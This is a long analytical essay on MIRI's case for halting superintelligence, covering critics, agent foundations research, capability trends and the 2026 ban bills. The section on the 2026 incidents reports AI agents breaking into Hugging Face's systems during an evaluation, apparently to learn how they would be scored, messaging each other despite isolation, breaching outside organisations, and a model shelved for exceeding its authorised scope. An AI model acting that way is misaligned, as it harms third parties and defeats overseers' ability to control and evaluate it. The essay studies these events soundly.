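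Barnett and colleagues make a similar point using the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world either. If AI systems spend years at that level of power, people could observe problems and correct them. MIRI would answer that success with such systems does not prove that the same methods will work on a stronger one. That is a good answer to anyone who says gradual progress makes superintelligence safe, but Collier was saying only that gradual progress might be enough.

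#### "Might" and "will"

Collier would have agreed that superintelligence has an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objected to the claim that no current plan could possibly work. Harms did not insist on that much certainty either. He wrote that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and that people could dispute Yudkowsky's confidence while still telling the world that the risk was too high.

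An invented calculation shows how someone can accept every part of MIRI's argument and not share its confidence. Suppose the argument has five steps, and each is 90 percent likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59*

or 59 percent. To be more than 90 percent sure of the conclusion, a person would have to be about 98 percent sure of each step. The result would be too low if disaster could also happen in a way that did not need all five steps, as MIRI might reasonably argue.

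The difference matters for policy because Collier thinks MIRI's strict limits on AI chips follow from its more extreme beliefs. Scher and colleagues disagree, and defend their limits even if the risk is only 10 percent. One defender of MIRI also argued for caution without relying on certainty, saying that AI experts' wide disagreement shows how poorly they understand what they are building, since nuclear physicists do not disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor. This is a good reason for caution, but such poor understanding is also a reason to doubt MIRI's forecasts.

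### Which critics MIRI should answer

Some readers thought MIRI should have spent more time arguing with informed sceptics. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one wrote that humanity's best hope was that MIRI's argument contained a flaw, and that critics were most likely to find it. This reader guessed that Barnett had put about 100 times as much effort into engaging with MIRI as MIRI had into engaging with him, at least in public.

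The reader also saw a political danger. If Congress considered a halt, AI companies would look for the best witnesses against it, and a respected researcher such as Turner might testify. Many AI researchers might also refuse to cooperate if they considered MIRI discredited. They could take jobs in a country that had not joined the halt instead of starting new careers.

Another reader thought MIRI should prioritise "curious and important newcomers", such as undecided policymakers and national security officials. These people have different questions from regular LessWrong users, and they are the ones who could bring about a halt. This reader also thought MIRI had held more public debates with its critics than almost any other organisation in the field. But both readers were disappointed by how little MIRI published for an organisation of its size.

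MIRI's leaders answered Barnett's criticism in 2023, and the book's online supplement responds to many objections at length. But one person who followed the 2023 exchange thought much of the early response was defensive and attacked claims Barnett had not made.

MIRI also cannot persuade officials without answering the experts they consult. The staff member who answered Dai acknowledged that policymakers struggle to tell whether Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, makes more sense than Yann LeCun, an equally famous researcher who does not share his fears. An official who cannot tell is likely to ask other specialists, and MIRI's case will suffer if most of them think MIRI has avoided the best objections.

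### The dispute over MIRI's record

In December 2025, MIRI asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many donors compare charities by measurable results. One reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and its budget for the last several years. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say what kind of work they were, how many hours they took and whether they had any effect.

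A MIRI employee defended not publishing complete lists, and said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. The reader objected that other charities with varied or changing projects, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, still had to explain themselves to donors who cared about results. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes and how MIRI knew, which failures had been reasonable bets, what the projects had cost, and what they showed about the staff's ability to carry out new ones.

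Speaking personally, the employee then called both the book and the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk", and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee also said that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones, and that MIRI's past would be of limited help in judging its future projects because it intended to try things it had never done before.

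People defending a fundraiser rarely admit so plainly that a major project failed. But the answer gave donors little to check. The Agent Foundations team's research could have been good and influential without making AI safer. MIRI was more cautious about the book than the employee was, writing in the appeal that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

The failed project is also hard to identify. The employee may have meant the engineering programme that began in 2017, but Soares had already written in December 2020 that it had largely failed. Or the description could refer to later experiments, about which MIRI has published little. A donor who doesn't know the project's name or cost cannot judge whether it was a reasonable risk.

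MIRI published a budget with a middle estimate of about $8 million for 2026, made up of $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes much of the governance work. MIRI said it still supported a small amount of alignment research by its own staff but gave no separate figure for it.

The employee also said that MIRI's staff seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of success, meaning that projects they give a 20 percent chance succeed about one time in five. This would be useful evidence against the charge of overconfidence, though predicting the success of one's own projects is different from predicting the end of humanity. The employee did not list past estimates and results, so donors could not check the claim.

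## Whether alignment research could succeed in time: the evidence since 2024

Research published since MIRI changed its priorities has not settled whether anyone can solve alignment in time. Theorists have proved new results about trust, concepts and learning, but there is no sign that anyone has applied any of them to a trained neural network. AI systems can now prove many of the theorems people give them, which would greatly speed up this work if finding proofs is the main obstacle. These systems have also become more capable at most other things, and in 2026 some acted well outside the limits their developers had set.

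### Trust between agents

Demski continued his research on tiling after he left MIRI. In "Understanding Trust", he and his colleagues studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

A standard puzzle shows why this helps. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth

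*0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45*

An agent that decides after seeing heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the flip, it would therefore have had a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent must know the rule by which it will make its later choices, but it doesn't have to predict those choices. This improves on their simpler theorems, in which the agent either fixes all its choices at once or is more or less assumed to trust itself.

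The assumptions are still very strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also know or overestimate the value of its best later choice, without knowing which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They wrote that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

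Progress since then has been slow. In his *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski described his second paper as an incremental improvement that allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own thinking. He wrote in *Coherent Care* that he had many ideas for the next theorem, but narrowing them down to an achievable step "has been difficult".

Demski has also made his models somewhat more realistic. His page at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a project with two logical inductors, one representing humanity's scientific progress and the other the progress of AI. Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second, and he hopes the answer will eventually lead to useful advice for people who build language models.

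### A theorem about shared concepts

Demski now places most of his hope in condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. It may be the most substantial result in agent foundations since the MIRI team broke up, because it addresses a difficulty in nearly every plan for alignment. People who want an AI system to avoid harm, for example, need some assurance that it has a concept of harm resembling theirs. *A summary of condensation* points out that the way a mind divides its model of the world into concepts often seems arbitrary.

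Eisenstat started from information theory, which studies how short a record of data can be. A reader usually has to unpack all of the shortest possible record to learn anything from it. Condensation instead concerns records that make particular questions easy to answer.

Demski explains the idea in *Condensation* with the example of a clerk at an information desk. The clerk keeps the answers in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The arrangement is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better.

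As a made-up example, suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Fluid mechanics needs 100 pages of its own, population dynamics needs 80, and both need the same 40 pages on differential equations. If each subject's notebook includes those 40 pages, the clerk needs 260 pages for a visitor who asks about both. Putting differential equations in a separate notebook, labelled for both subjects, reduces this to 220. The clerk's employer therefore has a reason to put shared ideas in their own notebooks, and these notebooks are the concepts.

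No set of notebooks can bring the cost below the amount of information in the answers. Eisenstat calls a set that reaches this limit a perfect condensation. His main theorem is that if two people's notebooks both come close enough to the limit, their contents will roughly correspond, so each person can translate the other's concepts. *Elementary Condensation*, by a reader who worked through the paper, describes the claim as roughly that there is a correct set of concepts for some data.

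If people and AI systems both organised their knowledge this well, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI. Demski wants to use the theory to define agency, alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) in a way that still works when the AI's concepts change.

Eisenstat's own list of open problems shows how far away this is. In *Research directions in condensation*, he illustrates a strong version of the theory with biased dice. Someone rolls each die many times but reports only combinations of rolls, such as the sum of two, and the hidden biases serve as the concepts. Eisenstat would like examples that are "a bit less artificial". He doubts that the colours of points in a picture would satisfy this version of the theory, partly because objects have details at many scales. Learning the rough shape of a tree, for example, also means learning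 something about its branches.

In other cases the correspondence is looser. For example, two people might summarise the path of a point that moves up or down at random by recording its position at different times. Their records do not match one for one, but a few entries in one person's record nearly determine each entry in the other's. Eisenstat does not know whether anyone can do better, and it is not obvious that a correspondence this loose would be good enough for a concept like harm.

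The theorem applies only where good condensations exist, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces them. Even if a network's concepts matched people's exactly, including the concept of harm, avoiding harm might not be one of its goals. MIRI's leaders raised this possibility in their answer to Barnett.

Researchers are also still using Garrabrant's earlier ideas. *Factored space models* (2024), which cites his work on finite factored sets, is a step toward a theory of cause and effect that applies to both detailed and simplified descriptions of the same system.

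### Learning in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has come closer to algorithms that a computer could run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the larger plan, which includes a hypothetical method by which an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. CORAL's recent papers address a much more basic problem. Most guarantees about learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment completely. That assumption cannot hold for an agent smaller than its world, or for one that has to deal with other agents as complex as itself.

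CORAL addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) analysed learners that use such hypotheses. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak asked when such learning is fast enough to be practical. They studied bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees the result.

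In their version, the true hypothesis gives only a range of possible results for each option, and an adversary may choose any result in the range. For example, suppose one option pays between 3 and 9 points on average and another between 4 and 5. A player who knew these ranges could guarantee 4 points a round by choosing the second option. The learner doesn't know the ranges at first. Its regret is the amount by which its total falls short of what the informed player could guarantee:

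*regret after T rounds = T × (best guaranteed reward) − (learner's expected total)*

Kosoy and Pathak proved that an efficient algorithm can keep this regret to roughly the square root of T, which no algorithm can do much better than. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds.

They introduced the method with a simpler, slower algorithm. The learner keeps a set of results it considers possible and chooses the option with the best guaranteed reward given that set. It repeats this choice for a block of rounds to average out most of the noise. If the average result falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the learner cannot keep making serious mistakes.

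The theorem covers only a narrow class of problems, those in which every relationship between choices, results and rewards is linear. The problems modern neural networks are used for are far outside this class. Kosoy and Pathak also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm can solve them all. They called the work "a small step" toward what alignment needs.

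So far the experiments are equally small. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested an agent based on Kosoy's theory on slot machines with two arms. When given the same starting beliefs as an ordinary Bayesian agent, it made the same choices, which confirmed that the program worked as intended. The experiment simulated the theory and did not involve a language model or any other large trained system.

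### New money for theory

Lack of money explains slow progress less well than it did when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Resolution's $160 million grant is the largest funding change, though it covers much more than agent foundations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also supports theoretical work through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, warns that without a useful theory of training, developers are in effect building AGI by trial and error.

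Most of that agenda concerns trained networks, including why training produces one behaviour and not another. But it also cites Kosoy's work and includes the problem of representing hypotheses so that an agent can both learn and plan efficiently. The stated aim is to obtain guarantees for agents that could run on leading AI companies' hardware, instead of relying on idealised agents that no computer could run. A government body has therefore adopted one of agent foundations' own problems and made closeness to real systems part of it.

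The older groups remain tiny by comparison. Kosoy's undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing. In it, Kosoy reported that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, and the last two paid Kosoy directly.

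Other theorists are organising too. *Matt Dellago* includes notices of the launch of AIXI Labs, which plans to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop protections against it, and of a five-day agent foundations conference for about 35 people in 2026. These suggest that the field survived the loss of its main employer, but they are little evidence of how soon it could solve anything.

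### What AI can already do for theorists

A small result from the summer of 2026 shows unusually clearly how people and AI systems divide theoretical work, because Mironov, who edited the report, listed who did what. The result concerns stopping complexity, a measure of how hard it is to single out a moment in a sequence of events. Researchers want to use it to make an AI cautious in unfamiliar situations. Cole Wyeth, a researcher who has also worked on AIXI, formulated the problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the main theorem. Wyeth sketched one of the proofs in the appendix, GPT-6 Astra produced the rest, and two AI systems wrote the first draft.

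In October 2026, OpenAI provided evidence on a much larger scale by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the argument that theorists should prepare problems for AI systems to solve was mostly speculation. Now a theorist with a precise conjecture has a realistic chance of getting a proof from one, possibly within days.

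But proving a stated theorem is only part of the work. In *Seeking Collaborators*, written in late 2024, Demski said he had identified several smaller goals that people could treat as mathematics problems. He added that new tiling theorems would need new ideas, and that finding them takes philosophical skill. Work on condensation also needs this skill. Eisenstat wrote that his definition of a nearly perfect condensation contains many somewhat arbitrary choices. An AI system could prove theorems about a hundred variants, but somebody would still have to decide which one describes what people mean by a concept.

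The possible gain therefore depends on how much of the work is proving. Suppose that a share *p* of a research programme consists of proofs and that AI makes these 100 times faster. The whole programme then goes faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)*

If proofs are half of the work, research speeds up by a factor of about 2, and a programme that would have taken 60 years would take about 30. If proofs are 90 percent of the work, the factor is about 9, and the same programme would take about six and a half years. MIRI believes alignment may take several generations, so its conclusion could still hold in the first case but would be in serious doubt in the second. Nobody has measured what share of agent foundations work is proofs, but Demski's remarks suggest that it is not close to 90 percent.

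AI systems are also starting to do practical alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. This is evidence that AI can contribute to alignment, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because someone had already identified those failures and could tell whether a fix had helped. MIRI mainly worries about failures that developers do not recognise until it is too late. A failure that has been reduced can also return in a stronger system.

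The alignment team at Arcadia Impact had less success. It built an automated system to speed up its own research, but reported in a post carried by LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026) that the system had not made the team more productive. The system was useful mainly for providing examples of how automated research goes wrong, which the team now plans to study. Arcadia's system may have been worse than Anthropic's. Another possible explanation for the different results is that AI does well on problems with a clear measure of success and poorly on researchers' other work.

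### How fast capabilities grew

The time available for alignment research depends on how soon developers reach superintelligence. In MIRI's autumn 2023 staff poll, the median forecast for AGI was 2032, and about a third of the time between the poll and that date has now passed.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026 it had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at 16 hours or more. The length of task that systems could complete had therefore grown more than 250-fold in roughly three years.

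Such growth makes 2032 look less alarmist than it did when the staff answered, but it does not confirm the date. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals, and its measure requires systems to succeed only half the time. METR also considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring anything beyond 16 hours, so the latest figures give only a rough idea of the pace.

Rapid growth in AI capabilities only partly supports MIRI's case, because the systems that are shortening the time left are also proving theorems. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the building of stronger AI. Developers have an advantage because they can usually tell from a test score whether a change has made a system more capable, while theorists have no similar score for a definition of trust.

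### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

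These incidents are good evidence that leading developers could not reliably keep their agents within authorised limits. They weaken the claim that modern AI is easy to direct, at least for agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Barnett observed that GPT-4 could give sensible answers about right and wrong, but a later system can still break into a company's computers while pursuing a task.

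These incidents are weaker evidence about what such systems would do with much greater power. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. This resembles a familiar problem in which training rewards success on a test and the system pursues the test too literally. MIRI can reply that it predicted exactly this kind of goal, slightly different from the intended one. Its critics can reply that developers can look for a known flaw in training and correct it. Anthropic's incident was also partly an ordinary security failure caused by faulty settings, which better procedures might prevent without any progress on alignment.

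OpenAI's assessment of a later model is in some ways more telling, because it came from planned tests rather than an accident. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, despite its commercial interest in releasing it, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model, which is how gradual progress is supposed to work in Collier's account. But the model had the problem even though OpenAI had known about the danger for months and had tried to reduce it.

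### What would change the estimate

MIRI's leaders can fairly claim that no theory is close to providing a guarantee for a trained system, and that developers have trouble controlling even their current systems. This does not justify near certainty that research will fail. Much of their pessimism formed when people had to do all the proving themselves, and that has changed. People who want the research to continue can point to the same change, and to Eisenstat's theorem as a sign that a very small group can still find new ideas. They do not yet have an example of one of those ideas solving a problem in a large AI system.

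The theorists' most persuasive success would be to use a theory such as condensation to identify a concept inside a network, then correctly predict how the network will behave in situations unlike its training. If this kept working on larger models without new adjustments for each one, anyone who gives research a negligible chance ought to raise their estimate. The case for research would also be stronger if an AI system proposed a definition that theorists had missed and that led to such predictions, since this would show that AI can help with concepts as well as proofs.

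If, after several more years, theorems about trust still require agents that change one response at a time and condensation still relies on dice, that would count in MIRI's favour. The evidence would be stronger than before because money and automated provers are now available, so it would be hard to blame a shortage of effort.

Progress with current AI systems is better measured by how often agents exceed their limits for a given amount of work, as counted by outside investigators, than by the total number of incidents, because companies are using far more agents than before. If this rate fell in successively stronger models, including for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained against, it would support the critics who expect developers to learn as they go. If each fix worked only until the next model found another way around it, MIRI's view would become more likely. Neither result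 could show how a system would behave once it could take over, so someone who shares MIRI's view of that moment would still have reason to worry even if the rate fell to zero.

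## Whether the call for a halt has gained ground

Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but neither government supports them. Serving politicians now publicly make MIRI's central demand, though it is still far from becoming law in either country. MIRI argued for a ban earlier and more bluntly than almost anyone, but the clearest evidence of influence on the bills concerns ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition.

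### Public attention

The Existential Risk Observatory, which had studied how Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article affected its readers, has also surveyed the general American public for almost four years. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) reports the results. For each survey, the Observatory recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who named AI, robots or computers counted as aware of the risk. The question did not mention AI, so it measured how many people thought of it unprompted.

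| Survey | Share aware | Rise per month since the previous survey | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.25 points | ChatGPT's first months; Yudkowsky's *TIME* article |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.25 points | The one-sentence statement on extinction; the Senate forum |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.45 points | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
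| Late 2026 | 34% | About 1 point | The AI incidents of the summer |

In a survey of 300 people, chance alone can easily move a result by 3 to 5 points. It could explain the 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024, but not the 10-point rise during 2026. People who take paid surveys may also differ from other Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory does not consider the 34 percent very meaningful alone and puts more weight on the increase. It tentatively attributes the increase to faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents.

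These surveys cannot isolate the effect of the *TIME* article. Awareness rose by 5 points around the time the article appeared, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time. An article can strongly affect its readers with little effect on the public as a whole, because most people never read it.

MIRI's leaders changed strategy partly because people seemed much readier to listen in 2023, but public awareness barely moved between April 2023 and April 2024. Journalists, scientists and senators were apparently paying attention well before most voters were. This is not a serious problem for MIRI's plan, which was aimed mainly at policymakers, but it suggests that the public was less receptive than it had seemed.

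The book came out in September 2025, near the end of a 20-month period in which awareness rose by 9 points. Nobody can tell from two surveys how much of the rise came after publication. Nobody could tell from sales either, since many buyers of such a book already agree with it.

### Support for a ban

Someone can name AI as a possible cause of extinction without thinking it likely or wanting a government to ban anything. The Existential Risk Observatory says its earlier studies found that people who were aware of the risk, and some who were not, often supported strong measures such as a government-imposed pause. But the agreement MIRI wants goes much further than a pause. To measure support for it, pollsters would have to mention foreign inspectors, limits on research and the threat of force. They would also have to ask whether people would still want a ban if China refused to join, because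 people would hear that objection in any real campaign.

Elections are a poor substitute for such a poll, because a town can reject a data centre without having an opinion about superintelligence. According to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that voters had responded well to policies against the advance of AI "in every part of this country". In the November midterm elections, communities across the United States voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. But Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

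There is better evidence that the call has gained ground among prominent people. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence research institute, says Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other well-known figures signed it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking American military officer.

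Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the new one asked for a prohibition and set a condition for lifting it, which is close to what MIRI means by a halt. MIRI had said in 2024 that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, and the two statements show how much further public figures were now willing to go. But Bannon, Rice and Mullen had all left office, so none of them had to answer to voters for signing or work out how to enforce a ban.

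### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought the call for a halt to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule. The rule lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it drafted the text with help from a parliamentary lawyer.

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it could displace, subvert or otherwise defeat the human authorities responsible. Defining superintelligence by its effects avoids arguments about how to compare a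 machine's intelligence with a person's. Like MIRI's draft agreement, the bill would impose restrictions before anyone had proof that a system fits the definition. It relies on the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the systems and resources that might lead to superintelligence.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower action against national security risks.

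Without the government's support, the bill had little chance of passing. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for Friday 13 November. Parliament gives very little time to bills of this kind, and on a Friday a single MP's objection can stop a bill whose debate is unfinished. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that MPs often use such bills to draw attention to a subject and press ministers. By that standard, the bill had some success within a week, because the government had to explain its refusal publicly.

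### The American bill

Sanders announced his own legislation on 3 September with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced a matching bill in the House the next day.

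Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of less advanced systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Afterwards, companies could resume with the department's permission.

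The threshold is ten times as high as the absolute ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded MIRI's limit but would fall below this one. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year, and large enough adjustments could compensate for better algorithms. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years to keep covering equally capable systems.

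*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than MIRI does. MIRI means AI far beyond any human at almost everything. The bill includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under that wording, a system about as good as people at many kinds of work might already be illegal, and developers would argue over what counts as a "broad range."

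The bill would also ban systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Researchers have already reported deception in existing systems. Much of the bill's effect would therefore depend on who ran the department, which could use this clause to stop most advanced AI or interpret it leniently and let nearly everything continue.

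A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it unusable. That power is closer to MIRI's off switch than to its halt, because officials could hold it in reserve.

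A milder proposal has more bipartisan support. In July 2026, Republicans and Democrats sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report on the two superintelligence bills. This is weaker than MIRI's similarly named off switch, which governments could use against an unwilling owner. A company's ability to shut down its own model doesn't give governments that power over the company or over projects abroad.

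#### Prospects in Congress

Some people inside the AI companies supported the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. In 2024, MIRI had not expected to win over most AI experts, and a few signatures do not show that it or anyone else has done so. But they make it harder for companies to present the ban as the work of people who do not understand the technology.

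Not every group worried about superintelligence joined Sanders and Casar. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the danger seriously but thought a "more measured approach" was necessary. He had himself called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, when the Democrats won control of both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona who helped introduce the House version, then said her party should make the pause and the ban a priority "on day 1". Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again in January 2027. They could expect friendlier committees, although neither Ansari's demand nor Sanders's speech commits the party's leaders. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding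 a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

### A halt or a slower race

Leaders of the largest AI companies responded to the events of 2026 by calling for "pacing" rather than a halt. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace their work.

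AI company leaders became more specific on 30 November. Phillips reports that Amodei announced Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which others in the industry immediately attacked. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes.

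Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the danger of extinction. Sanders made the same point by saying that the driver of a car heading for a cliff should brake, not merely ease off the accelerator.

This goes too far, because delay could help if researchers are close to solving alignment. Suppose developers would reach superintelligence in four years at their present speed, and halving that speed would give researchers eight. Pacing would succeed if alignment takes seven years, but if it takes thirty, developers would still reach superintelligence 22 years too early. The dispute over whether to halt or pace development is therefore largely the old dispute about how hard alignment is. MIRI thinks alignment may take generations, in which case a six-week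 delay makes no practical difference.

One part of OpenAI's proposal could lead to a halt. Altman and Brockman wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. If MIRI is right that nobody can do this for superintelligence, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to refuse permission until someone could. The rule might not stop any development if the companies decide for themselves which safeguards are sufficient. Casar's objection to voluntary commitments applies to that case, since he said that companies in no other industry set limits according to their own tolerance for risk.

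FLI takes a position between the two. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed calls for pacing but wanted compulsory licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, with AI systems that improve themselves first. This would stop one route to superintelligence and allow much other AI development to continue under licence.

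#### The governments that matter most

MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China, and Trump has refused the kind of agreement it wants. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. He added that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would keep its lead over China. MIRI argues that nobody would win, because the first country to build superintelligence would be destroyed along with the rest. Trump's administration has also issued an executive order that rules out requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a new model.

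He did accept voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, so it may give some force to the companies' talk of pacing, but it does not prevent any company from building superintelligence.

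China's response was also cool. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with a ban but equally with the belief that China can control whatever it builds. After Trump and Xi met in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. These measures place no limit on either country, but they are a small step in the direction MIRI wants, since Scher and colleagues had suggested a hotline as one of the first stages toward their agreement.

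Other governments went a little further. Aguirre noted that in the same week Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and that the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing". None of the 22 could stop American or Chinese companies, but together they could support a later agreement by denying chips or customers to anyone who didn't join it.

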